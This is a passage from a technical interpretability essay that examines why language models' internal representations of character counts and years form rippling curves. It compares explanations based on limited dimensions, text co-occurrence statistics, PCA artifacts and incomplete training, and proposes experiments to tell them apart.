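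For σ = 1, the first six solutions are k = 2.03, 3.29, 4.91, 6.36, 7.98 and 9.48, or about 0.65, 1.05, 1.56, 2.02, 2.54 and 3.02 cycles over the range. These waves account for 45, 20, 9, 6, 4 and 3% of the variance, respectively. So the first two or three components show a smooth open loop, and the later ones add ripples.

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so the ripples don't require a shortage of dimensions. They come from representing exponential similarity as a set of points.

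### The similarity does not ring

The clearest difference from the capacity-resolution account is in the similarity matrix. With enough dimensions, the inner products reproduce the exponential, which is positive everywhere and always decreases with distance, so the matrix has no negative band or second positive band.

Researchers usually subtract the average vector first, and this centering could in principle create a second band. It subtracts each value's average similarity to all the others, which is lower near the ends of the range, so the centered similarity can rise again toward the far end.

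For σ = 1 and 150 characters, the centered similarity of the first count with itself is 0.70. Its similarity to later counts reaches zero at about 55 characters, falls to −0.23 at about 116, and then rises to −0.16 at the far end. For every starting point and every kernel length, the curve never gets back above zero once it has crossed it. The curve bends upward throughout as one value moves away from the other, so only its far end could be positive again, and working through the formula shows that the far end stays below zero whenever the curve has already crossed it. On a circle, centering subtracts the same constant everywhere, so a similarity that only falls with distance still only falls after centering.

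Dropping the later components doesn't produce much of a ripple either. With σ = 1 and only the first six waves, a count in the middle or at either end of the line still has no second positive band, because the faster waves are too weak to lift the similarity above zero again. Truncation produces ringing when the waves it keeps are about equally strong, as in the capacity-resolution account.

A shorter kernel makes the waves more equal in variance. At σ = 0.1, or 7.5 characters, the first wave has less than twice the variance of the sixth, but the six together hold only 47% of the total, and the rest is spread over many faster waves. An exponential similarity can't produce six nearly equal components that account for almost all of the variance.

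Text statistics could still produce ringing. The vectors copy whatever the table contains, so a table whose values rise again at some distance would give a curve that rings. This can happen with written years. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Karkada and colleagues tested, reads years digit by digit, so years that share their last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, get similar vectors. The bright bands away from the diagonal of its similarity matrix come from these shared digits, not from limited dimensions.

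### Years, months and deleted pairs

The team trained word embeddings on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion tokens and the 25,000 most common words. Two words counted as appearing together if they were at most 16 words apart, and closer pairs got more weight. The co-occurrence entries for pairs of months fit a periodic exponential well, apart from the diagonal. The entries for pairs of years fit an exponential after the team shifted them by a constant, because distant years appear together less often than chance predicts.

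The team estimated the kernel from the table of word counts and used it to predict the shape of the embeddings, which is a better test than fitting waves to the embeddings directly. Plotting any two components of the year vectors against each other should give a specific Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two waves at right angles. The curves for the years 1700 to 2020 match the predictions closely, as do the leading components in Gemma 2 2B. The relative sizes of the waves also match, but their absolute sizes usually don't. The team attributes this mismatch to the real table having about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whereas the simple theory assumes none are negative.

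Exceptions to the symmetry may be the best evidence for the text-statistics account. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, which appear in so many Wikipedia articles that they break the symmetry. "May" lies off the circle of months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it stays off the circle when the prompt is only that word, but moves closer through the layers when the prompt makes clear that it means the month. A theory based only on available dimensions would not predict distortions at these particular words.

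To test whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months, the team replaced the frequency of every pair of months with the frequency expected by chance, which set all those entries to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, and the similarities between months closely matched the original values of those entries.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the time of year affects the whole vocabulary. Just ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order without any month pairs, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the paper's model of this effect, each word i has a favorite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

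P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is a bump that peaks at zero. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, how often they meet depends only on the distance between their favorite times. The eigenvalues of the resulting waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects them.

In this experiment, limiting the number of dimensions restores the circle, but the circle's waves come from the text. The vectors would reproduce the altered table, including its zeros, if they had one dimension for each word in the vocabulary. They have only 1,000 dimensions, so they keep only the table's strongest patterns, one of which is the seasonal cycle.

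In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They prove that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, that group determines the coordinates. For shifts around a circle, the coordinates are the usual sines and cosines. For 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, the transformations are transposition and inversion, and the theory predicts two interleaved circles. The predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned ones. For stars and other objects in the sky, rotations give spherical harmonics, the spherical equivalent of sines and cosines. Five of the seven language models they examined had components in the predicted order.

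These results make it more plausible that the symmetry of the data determines the family of shapes. But they don't apply exactly to a quantity with two ends, because shifting every value by one pushes the last value past the end of the range. For counts and positions, the relevant prediction is still the exponential solution on an interval.

### Character counts have no words of their own

The co-occurrence account fits years and months because those are words. No token means "42 characters since the last line break", so the co-occurrence table has no row for that count.

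The curve in Llama-3.1-8B counts against one version of the statistical account, in which every token is labeled with its count and the curve reflects how often the labels appear near each other. A window of 16 words covers roughly 90 to 100 characters, so nearby counts would often appear together and distant ones less often. But if every line were 150 characters long, 148 would also often appear near 4, because the next line starts right after the break, and the labels would form a closed circle. Sinii and Balagansky tested open models on exactly this kind of text, and the Llama curve advances by only about four-fifths of a turn while also climbing along a third direction, so its ends don't meet. The model also doesn't receive the labels, so it has to calculate them before their statistics could matter.

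Another version, based on the seasonal-word model, treats the count as a hidden variable like the time of year. It requires many words to be more common at some counts than at others, but in automatically wrapped prose few words are. The line break does depend strongly on the count, and the first word of a line tends to be longer than average because it did not fit on the line before. On a line of 150 characters, the next word is also almost equally unpredictable at counts 10 and 40, yet Haiku separates low counts more finely than high ones.

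In source code and poetry, the starts and ends of lines have their own vocabulary, and a model trained on both may use such cues. If these cues shaped the curve, it should have irregularities at common line limits such as 80 characters, much as the curve of years has kinks at the wars. Nobody has reported looking for these irregularities. The counting heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku calculate the count from token lengths and the distance to the last line break rather than from vocabulary.

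Position embeddings pose the same problem, because GPT-2's position 300 is not a word either, and any word can occur there. Text could still affect the position curve by determining how far back a model needs to look, though Luo and Love's results with models trained on permuted articles rule out ordinary word order as the cause.

So the text-statistics account is strong for written numbers, dates and months, where it predicts the details, but weak for the character count. A count that a network calculates can still produce waves if neighboring counts have similar vectors.

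### PCA finds waves in anything smooth

PCA produces ripples even from a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's result, used as a baseline in the last section, covers all the principal components. In a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the components were clean cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on, and plotting them in pairs gave Lissajous curves. Component n holds 6/(π²n²) of the variance. The result holds for steps from any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps spread over many more directions than there are steps. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions and 150 value means would meet that condition.

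The cause is again translation symmetry. If the similarity of two points depends mostly on how far apart they are in the sequence, the matrix that PCA decomposes is approximately circulant, so its eigenvectors are approximately waves. The same thing happens in physics models of atoms on a regular grid, where *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the components to the grid's own wave patterns.

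Neuroscientists have had this problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA returns oscillations for signals that don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording explain that this happens with signals that vary smoothly in time or space, and with copies of one brief signal shifted to different times. The second case resembles the ten features in Haiku's count, each of which responds over its own stretch of the line. Identical, evenly spaced bumps would give wave-shaped components even if no part of the network computed a sine or cosine.

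The curve is real, though the word "phantom" can suggest otherwise. PCA doesn't move the points. A random walk in many dimensions does bend away from every straight line, and the value means do lie on a curved path. But this doesn't show that the network learned waves because they are useful. A Lissajous figure shows that neighboring values have similar vectors, which any theory of how a network represents counts would predict.

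PCA can't create ringing in a similarity matrix computed from the full vectors, because rotating the axes leaves all inner products unchanged. The random walk's centered similarity doesn't ring, since it crosses zero only once. Keeping only the first six components doesn't add a second positive band for points in the middle or at the ends.

The table compares these alternatives with the equal-weight code from the theory section, for a line of 150 characters. Gurnee and colleagues measured Haiku's total and its ringing, and the other values follow from the formulas.

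| Curve | Variance in components 1 to 6 (%) | Total | Second positive band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2 | 91% | no |
| Exponential similarity over 75 characters | 45, 20, 9, 6, 4, 3 | 86% | no |
| The same, with a counting error of 5 characters | 53, 22, 10, 6, 3, 2 | 96% | no |
| Exponential similarity over 7.5 characters | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 47% | no |
| Six equal half-waves | 17 each | 100% | yes |
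| Haiku's character count | not published | 95% | yes |

The third row matters for Haiku, where six components capture 95% of the variance. An exponential similarity can reach that share if the model makes counting errors. Without them, six components capture at most about 91%, however long the kernel. Miscounting by about 5 characters blurs the model's mean for each value, which weakens the fast waves and raises the share to about 96%. The 95% figure is therefore no evidence against a smooth curve that nobody optimized, but the ringing is, because blurring an exponential doesn't create a second band.

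### Probes can ring when the curve does not

Part of the evidence for ringing in Haiku comes from the weights of linear probes, and probes can introduce ringing of their own. A probe for count 42 must respond to 42 and not to 35 or 50. If those counts have similar vectors, the probe has to cancel the part they share and amplify their differences, so it gives extra weight to the faster waves.

This is easiest to calculate for least-squares probes, each trained to output 1 for its own count and 0 for all others. Suppose wave n has variance vₙ in the value means, and the noise has variance s in every direction. Wave n then contributes to the similarity between probe weights in proportion to

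vₙ / (vₙ + s)².

A wave's contribution is close to 1/vₙ when the wave is much stronger than the noise and close to vₙ/s² when it is much weaker. Both values are small, so waves about as strong as the noise contribute most. When a similarity is made mostly of waves from one band of frequencies, it ripples.

In one example, the similarity between value means follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 characters, so it never falls below zero. If the noise has a tenth of the strongest wave's variance, the similarity between probe weights dips below zero and has a second peak of about 0.14 at a separation of 27 characters. If the noise has a hundredth of that wave's variance and the value means stay the same, the second peak rises to about 0.45 and moves in to about 20 characters.

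Gurnee and colleagues used logistic probes, which differ in detail but also have to separate neighboring counts. They found ringing in the value means and the feature vectors too, so probes can't explain all of the ringing. But they used probes to measure how the peaks sharpened and the ringing grew from layer 0 to layer 3, and a drop in noise alone would cause both changes, so this trend is weaker evidence for a fixed number of dimensions than it first appears. Repeating the comparison with value means at each layer would remove this doubt.

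### Choosing a null model

To test whether a curve has more structure than smoothness requires, researchers can compare it with artificial data that lack the extra structure. Which explanations this rules out depends on which properties of the real data the artificial data keep.

The simplest test is to shuffle the labels. Storan and colleagues did this for the months, using a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The predicted and learned positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. This shows that the order is real. But shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbors, so any smooth curve would pass, including a random walk.

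Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, made a stricter comparison using the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each detector is a neuron that responds to curves in a limited range of orientations. They trained a dictionary method that groups directions into blocks, and one 16-dimensional block covered every orientation. They then showed the network artificial curves rotated through 360° and split the block's response into harmonics, which are waves that complete a whole number of cycles per rotation.

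The first harmonic accounted for 58.9% of the variance, the second 18.3%, the third 12.0% and the fourth 7.2%. Since sines and cosines can describe any response on a circle, the team tested whether noise could produce such values. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then accounted for only 0.04% each. The real values were 470 and 314 times as large, so the team could rule out noise and the dictionary method as their source.

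However, the noise was independent from one orientation to the next, while a network's response to a curve at 40° should resemble its response at 41°. A fairer comparison is a response that varies smoothly and has no other structure. If similarity falls exponentially with distance around the circle, and the kernel length is chosen to match the first two harmonics, the formula from the theory section predicts 8.5% for the third harmonic and 4.9% for the fourth. The measured values are several hundred times the noise but only about 1.5 times these predictions, and a slightly different smooth curve might close that gap too.

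The higher harmonics are still real, and parts of the network may use them. Fel and colleagues suggest that neurons that respond equally to curves 180° apart read the second harmonic. But their test can't show that either usefulness or a shortage of dimensions explains why the network has these harmonics.

A smooth null model for Haiku's count would consist of random vectors for counts 1 to 150. The similarity between vectors would fall with the distance between their counts about as fast as it does for the real value means, but it would not rise again at larger distances. Brain researchers already use null models of this kind. *Neurophysiological signatures of cortical micro-architecture*, for example, compares brain maps with randomized maps that keep the similarity between neighboring regions. Running the same PCA on many sets of random count vectors would give a range for each component's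 variance. The capacity-resolution account predicts that the real variances fall outside these ranges, with the first six closer to equal and a steeper drop after them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that components with equal true variances will seem to have steadily declining variances in a finite sample, because chance makes some measured variances larger than others and PCA sorts the components from largest to smallest. A gentle decline in the measured variances therefore doesn't rule out equal weights.

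Splitting the data in half corrects for this. Researchers can find the components from one half of the documents, then measure their variance by multiplying each value's coordinate in the first half by its coordinate in the second and averaging over values. Noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out. Finding the components from a third set of documents instead avoids favoring one half. *Delineating between-subject heterogeneity in alpha networks with Spatio-Spectral Eigenmodes* repeated a split-half PCA 500 times on brain networks to check which components were reproducible. Reproducible waves aren't necessarily meaningful, though, because both halves come from the same smooth curve and would give the same waves.

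Changing the range of values, as in the control described earlier for the open models, is more informative on that point, because the principal components of a smooth sequence stretch to fit whatever range one analyzes. The curve of years does this, keeping its general shape whatever the first and last year.

The most direct control for ringing is to compute the similarity between the full mean vectors for different values, without PCA or probes, and report the distance and height of the second band. Doing this without centering shows whether subtracting an average created the band. Centering is also useful because it can reveal negative similarities that a large vector common to all counts might hide. Taking the two means in each comparison from different halves of the documents would keep shared sampling noise from adding to their similarity.

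## What would show that the ripples are an optimization artifact?

If ringing appears in the full mean vectors, PCA and probes can't have caused it, but training still could have, because it may not have found the best weights. The ripples could be an accident of training in three ways, which need different tests.

Training might have ended in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. It might have stopped too soon, when more steps would have smoothed the ripples away. Or several curves might work equally well, and the starting weights happened to lead to a rippled one. In that last case, the rippled curve is optimal but so are smoother ones, so optimality doesn't explain the ripples.

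### Getting stuck

The particle simulation of Gurnee and colleagues, in which each point attracts its near neighbors and repels the rest, sometimes gets stuck. The problem is worst in three dimensions, where the points move on the surface of an ordinary sphere and a loop that starts as a random tangle crosses itself. Two crossing strands can't get around each other without leaving the surface, but in higher dimensions they have room to.

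The team gives two remedies. One is to widen the attractive zone until the loop relaxes into a great circle, then narrow the zone again. The other is to run the simulation in four dimensions and then drop to three. The points occasionally settle badly even in higher dimensions, and widening the zone before narrowing it usually fixes that too.

The ripples don't depend on the optimization getting stuck, since a loop that starts as a clean great circle still bends when the zone narrows. A tangled loop should also produce an isolated bright spot in the similarity matrix wherever two distant stretches of the loop cross. Ringing produces bands parallel to the diagonal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's matrix has these bands.

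The evidence from trained toy models is less reassuring. The discrete units in the circle model may be an optimization failure at the smallest length scale, and Anthropic's 2023 notes describe two other effects of training on geometry. In a model with two hidden dimensions, data points occasionally formed two circles of different sizes, which the team thought was probably a quirk of optimizing in two dimensions. Some models also formed clean shapes only after longer training.

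The simulation's first remedy would also test the discrete units, though nobody has reported trying it. One would train the circle model at a large length scale, where it represents a continuous ring, and then shrink the scale in small steps. If this reached a lower loss than training from scratch at the small scale, the discrete units would be a failure of optimization.

### Why plain low-rank approximation can't get stuck

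The truncation argument from the theory section is easier to judge, because we know its best solution. Let A be the ideal 150 × 150 similarity matrix, and let U be a table that gives each count k numbers. Training adjusts U to minimize

‖UUᵀ − A‖²,

the squared error added up over all pairs of counts.

The gradient is zero only when UUᵀ consists of some of A's waves, each at its full eigenvalue. Suppose the network has kept a wave with eigenvalue λᵢ and is missing a stronger one with eigenvalue λⱼ. Now rotate the weaker wave's direction by a small angle t toward the stronger one. Multiplying out the squares shows that the loss changes by

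−2λᵢ(λⱼ − λᵢ) sin² t,

which is negative, so the loss starts falling immediately. A coordinate that the network doesn't use yet can also lower the loss by growing along any missing wave. Every stopping point except the best one is therefore a saddle, a place where the ground is level but slopes down in at least one direction. Gradient descent can linger near a saddle, but a small random push sends it onward.

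This result is well established. Earlier work described in *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) proved it for linear networks, with the top principal components as the best solution. In *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017) prove a stronger version, which also guarantees that saddles are steep enough to leave efficiently. They assume that the weakest wave kept is at least 15 times as strong as the strongest wave dropped. In the example where the similarity peak reaches zero at 12 characters, the ratio is only 1.2, because the waves with three and four cycles have eigenvalues of 9.9 and 8.5. Gradient descent still can't get stuck in this example, but it may take longer to replace the wrong wave with the right one.

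The ringing in a truncated similarity matrix is therefore part of the best solution. With seven dimensions, the constant and the waves with one to three cycles leave 29% of the squared similarity unexplained. Replacing the three-cycle waves with four-cycle waves would leave 33% unexplained.

Real networks solve harder problems. Srebro and Jaakkola point out in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations* that when errors in some entries matter more than errors in others, there is generally no closed-form solution, and locally optimal solutions arise. A network trained on more low counts than high ones weights errors unevenly in this way, and normalization and ReLUs take it further from the simple case. The result therefore rules out a bad local minimum for the theory's curve, but not for Haiku's.

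### Stopping early looks like running out of dimensions

Unfinished training is the more serious worry, because gradient descent tends to learn slow waves before fast ones. Stopping training early cuts off the fast waves, just as a limit on dimensions does.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out why. They studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, which starts with tiny random weights. The relation between its inputs and desired outputs splits into independent patterns, each with a strength s. If the network starts with a small amount a₀ of a pattern, after time t it has learned

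a(t) = s e^{2st/τ} / (e^{2st/τ} − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. Learning a pattern almost completely takes a time of (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so a pattern half as strong takes about twice as long.

To apply this to counts, suppose the network receives a count and must output its ideal similarity to all 150 counts, again with the 12-character peak. The patterns are now the waves, and their strengths are the eigenvalues. If we scale the constant wave's strength to 1 and start every wave at a strength of one millionth, the waves with one to six cycles reach half their final strength after 7.0, 7.5, 8.3, 9.5, 11.5 and 14.8 τ. The wave with nine cycles takes about 50 τ.

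In this model, the inner products of the hidden vectors equal the part of the similarity matrix that the network has learned so far. The table compares a network with only seven hidden dimensions to one with 150 whose training stops at different times. The values were calculated from the formula, without subtracting the average vector.

| Hidden dimensions | Training time | Lowest similarity | Second peak | Squared similarity not yet explained |
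|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | to the end | −0.19 at 31 characters | 0.13 at 53 characters | 29% |
| 150 | 9 τ | −0.10 at 30 characters | 0.03 at 50 characters | 22% |
| 150 | 25 τ | −0.07 at 17 characters | 0.04 at 26 characters | 1.5% |
| 150 | 60 τ | −0.02 at 16 characters | 0.02 at 22 characters | 0.4% |

At 9 τ, the wide network has ringing in almost the same places as the narrow one, although it has far more dimensions than it needs. Given enough time, the ringing moves inward and fades, because the ideal similarity has none. It is hard to tell from the loss when the ringing has gone. Between 25 and 60 τ, the loss falls by only about one percent of its starting value, so its graph would look flat while the ringing was still shrinking.

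The wide network's second peak is weaker because its cutoff is softer. At 9 τ it has learned 77% of the three-cycle wave and 32% of the four-cycle wave. Strong ringing requires waves of nearly equal strength up to a sharp cutoff, but gradient descent learns such waves at nearly the same time, which softens the cutoff. Smaller starting weights sharpen it only slightly. Starting each wave at a trillionth and stopping at 18 τ raises the second peak only to about 0.08. Early stopping can therefore explain faint ringing more easily than strong ringing.

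Saxe and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that learned facts about animals and plants. Partway through training, its output for whether a salmon can fly rose, then fell. The network had learned what animals share but not yet what separates birds from fish, so it gave the salmon some of the canary's properties. A second peak at 50 characters is the same kind of temporary mistake about two counts that should be unrelated. A network with one layer of weights never makes this mistake, because it learns all patterns at the same rate.

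*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the idea beyond linear networks. It proves that a narrow network's best solution has a matching point in any wider network of the same type where the gradient is also zero, usually a saddle. If the wide network starts with small weights, it can pass close to a series of these saddles, gaining one or a few effective units each time. Partway through training, it can therefore compute the same thing as a fully trained narrow network, so we can't tell from a single snapshot whether a network was limited by too few dimensions or too little training.

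In linear networks, these steps occur because some patterns are stronger than others, and the network learns equally strong patterns together. In a simplified form of attention without the softmax, the steps come from the starting weights instead. The head with the largest starting weights grows first, even if the patterns are equally strong. This could matter for Haiku, where each of the first heads to estimate the count contributes roughly one direction. A partly trained model might have too few directions because some heads don't contribute yet.

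The theory has limits, since large random starting weights generally remove the steps and certain activation functions, such as tanh, can too. The team analyzed the dynamics only in two-layer networks, though simulations of several deeper ones showed similar steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the link between these dynamics and the specialization of attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers.

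### Watching the curve form

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked how a small transformer represented character counts as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed line width. The model became accurate abruptly, at about the time that an ordered, one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged.

Chaudhari also removed the directions that hold the count at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing them raised the loss and suppressed the prediction of line breaks more and more. The model therefore came to depend on the count gradually, even though its accuracy changed abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns more generally that a sudden drop in loss doesn't mean any one component changed suddenly.

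Training showed two signs of escape from a saddle. The attention weights changed mostly along a few directions, and for a while the loss curved downward along one direction. Smaller starting weights also slowed the transition, as the theory predicts.

For such a sweep, the formula of Saxe and colleagues predicts that making the starting weights ten times smaller in both layers delays a wave by (τ/s) ln 10. In the example above, this delay is 2.4 τ for the one-cycle wave and 5.2 τ for the six-cycle wave. Smaller starting weights should therefore delay the waves and spread them out in time. Plotting when each wave appears at each starting scale would test this in the line-break model.

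Chaudhari's results cover when the curve forms and when the model begins to rely on it, but not whether a smoother curve would have worked as well. An ordered, one-dimensional curve can be a gently bent line, so its emergence doesn't imply ringing or a particular number of waves. With a single line width, the model could be tracking the number of characters remaining rather than the number so far.

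Other small models support the idea that transformers can add directions in stages. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes a simplified transformer trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Its outer layers quickly collapsed to essentially one direction and stayed there while attention changed. New directions grew only later. A researcher who stopped training midway could have concluded that the task needed just one dimension.

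Width can also affect whether training succeeds. The small transformers in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* learned to compare items in a ranked chain. For chains of more than 15 items, they needed a hidden dimension of 64 instead of 32 to grok reliably, meaning that their accuracy on new cases jumped late in training. A wider network may therefore have a better curve only because it was easier to train. The paper also reports all its measurements at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on new kinds of comparisons, so they describe one moment in training rather than the end.

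### Equally good curves

A linear network also shows how training can determine which of many equally good curves a network learns. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, the hidden layer contains an arbitrary invertible matrix Q, and the output weights contain its inverse. The two cancel, so Q changes the hidden layer's curve without changing any output.

For example, in a seven-dimensional network with equal weights on the constant and the waves with one, two and three cycles, the hidden similarity rings. Shrinking the three waves to ¾, ½ and ¼ of the constant's weight, and enlarging the output weights to compensate, leaves the network's answers exactly the same. But as the theory section showed, the hidden similarity no longer falls below zero. If training starts with small weights, Q is close to a rotation, which leaves all similarities unchanged. So in this network, small starting weights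 determine whether the hidden layer rings.

Noise in the hidden vectors breaks the tie among the ways of dividing a wave's strength between the two layers. If the network has shrunk a wave, noise makes it harder to read, and larger output weights amplify the noise along with the wave. A penalty on large weights also breaks the tie, because it favors an even split. The capacity-resolution account depends on noise, whereas the even split can produce the same ringing without it, so changing the noise would distinguish the two explanations.

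Ties can also arise when the last dimension can hold only one wave of a pair. With six dimensions including the constant, the best approximation on a circle uses both one-cycle waves, both two-cycle waves, and only one of the two three-cycle waves. Any phase of that last wave works equally well, so the phase depends on the random initialization. Different runs would then have the same loss but ripples in different places, and no matrix could map every count's point on the curve to the next count's point.

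### Experiments that could decide

The table lists what each explanation predicts. "Stuck" means training ended in a bad local minimum, "unfinished" means training stopped too soon, and "tie" means several curves are equally good.

| Experiment | If the code is optimal | If the ripples are an artifact | If text statistics cause them | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train much longer | the waves stay the same | unfinished: faster waves appear, and ringing moves inward and fades | the waves settle at the strengths found in the text | not as a test of ripples |
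| Restart from new random weights | same loss and same waves | stuck: losses differ, and the best runs have different ripples; tie: same loss, different waves | same waves each time | only in the simulation |
| Add dimensions | faster waves and a narrower peak | unfinished: little change after equal training | no change once the text's main waves fit | in small models, mostly on other tasks |
| Change the noise | more noise gives slower waves | no change, except through training speed | no change | no |
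| Compare with the known optimum | no gap | stuck or unfinished: a gap; tie: no gap | no gap when approximating the text's table, perhaps one on the counting task | by calculation only |
| Remove the fastest waves and retrain the layers that read them | small counting errors grow | tie: the loss recovers | line breaks recover | no; Gurnee and colleagues removed leading components without retraining |
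| Penalize curvature and compare the loss | the loss rises as the curve flattens | tie: the curve flattens at the same loss | line breaks stay as good | no |

The last two tests can't detect unfinished training. A half-trained network relies on the waves it has learned, so removing them would hurt its performance even if further training would add many more. One has to rule out unfinished training before relying on these tests.

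Todd and colleagues came closest to running the first test when they applied ordinary fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B, which greatly improved line breaks but hardly changed the curve. This is some evidence that the curve was already finished, even though the rest of the mechanism was not. But the training was short and adjusted only the early layers, so slower changes to the curve might not have had time to appear.

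The third test can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that extra hidden units hardly changed how fast linear networks learned, but that extra heads made the simplified attention learn faster. If researchers compare a narrow and a wide transformer after the same number of training steps, the wide one may have more waves only because it has learned faster. They should train both until the waves stop changing.

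### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a small network to output the ideal similarities described above and finds a second peak at about 50 characters. The network may have had too few dimensions, had too little training time, or learned all the waves in its training target. Two changes can distinguish these cases, according to the same formula.

| Hidden dimensions | Second peak at 9 τ | Second peak at 60 τ |
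|---|---|---|
| 7 | 54 characters | 53 characters |
| 13 | 50 characters | 29 characters |
| 150 | 50 characters | 22 characters, barely visible |

The first step is to train about six times as long. If the second peak moves inward by more than a third, the ripples were still forming when training stopped. If it moves by less than a tenth, they had finished forming, and the next step is to raise the number of dimensions from 7 to 13 and train to the end again. A limit on dimensions predicts that the peak will move from 53 to 29 characters, so a shift inward of more than a third would show that dimensions were the limit. If the peak still moves by less than a tenth, the target contains no faster waves, and the next step is to change the target itself. For a network trained on text, this would mean changing which words occur together. In either test, a shift between a tenth and a third would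 be inconclusive.

These thresholds are easy to meet with a modest number of runs. If the peak's position varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 characters, the difference between two groups of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.3 characters. The predicted shift of 24 characters is 18 times as large.

The remaining question is whether the task needs the ripples. Here the researcher would use a second network, which has to report the count itself from vectors of length 1, with noise of 0.1 in each direction. Suppose it learns waves with one, two and three cycles, all equally strong. A natural penalty on curvature is the squared size of

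μᵥ₊₁ − 2μᵥ + μᵥ₋₁,

which is zero where three neighboring value means lie evenly spaced on a straight line. A wave's contribution grows with the fourth power of its frequency, so the three-cycle wave contributes 83% of the penalty, although it has only a third of the variance. A moderate penalty will therefore remove mostly that wave.

If the other two waves take over the fast wave's share, the length formula predicts that the typical counting error will rise from 1.1 to 1.5 characters. An increase of at least 0.3 characters would support the view that the network needs the fast wave for resolution. An increase below 0.1 would mean that the network has another way to read the count, and that the ripples were only one of several shapes that work. The experiment has to keep the length of the vectors fixed, because otherwise the network could compensate for losing the fast wave by lengthening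 them.

The same test would be nearly useless in a model that already miscounts by 5 characters before it uses the curve, as Haiku may. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error would rise only from 5.12 to 5.22 characters, or 2%. We could not tell a necessary ripple from an unnecessary one by so small a difference, so the network should receive the exact count as its input.
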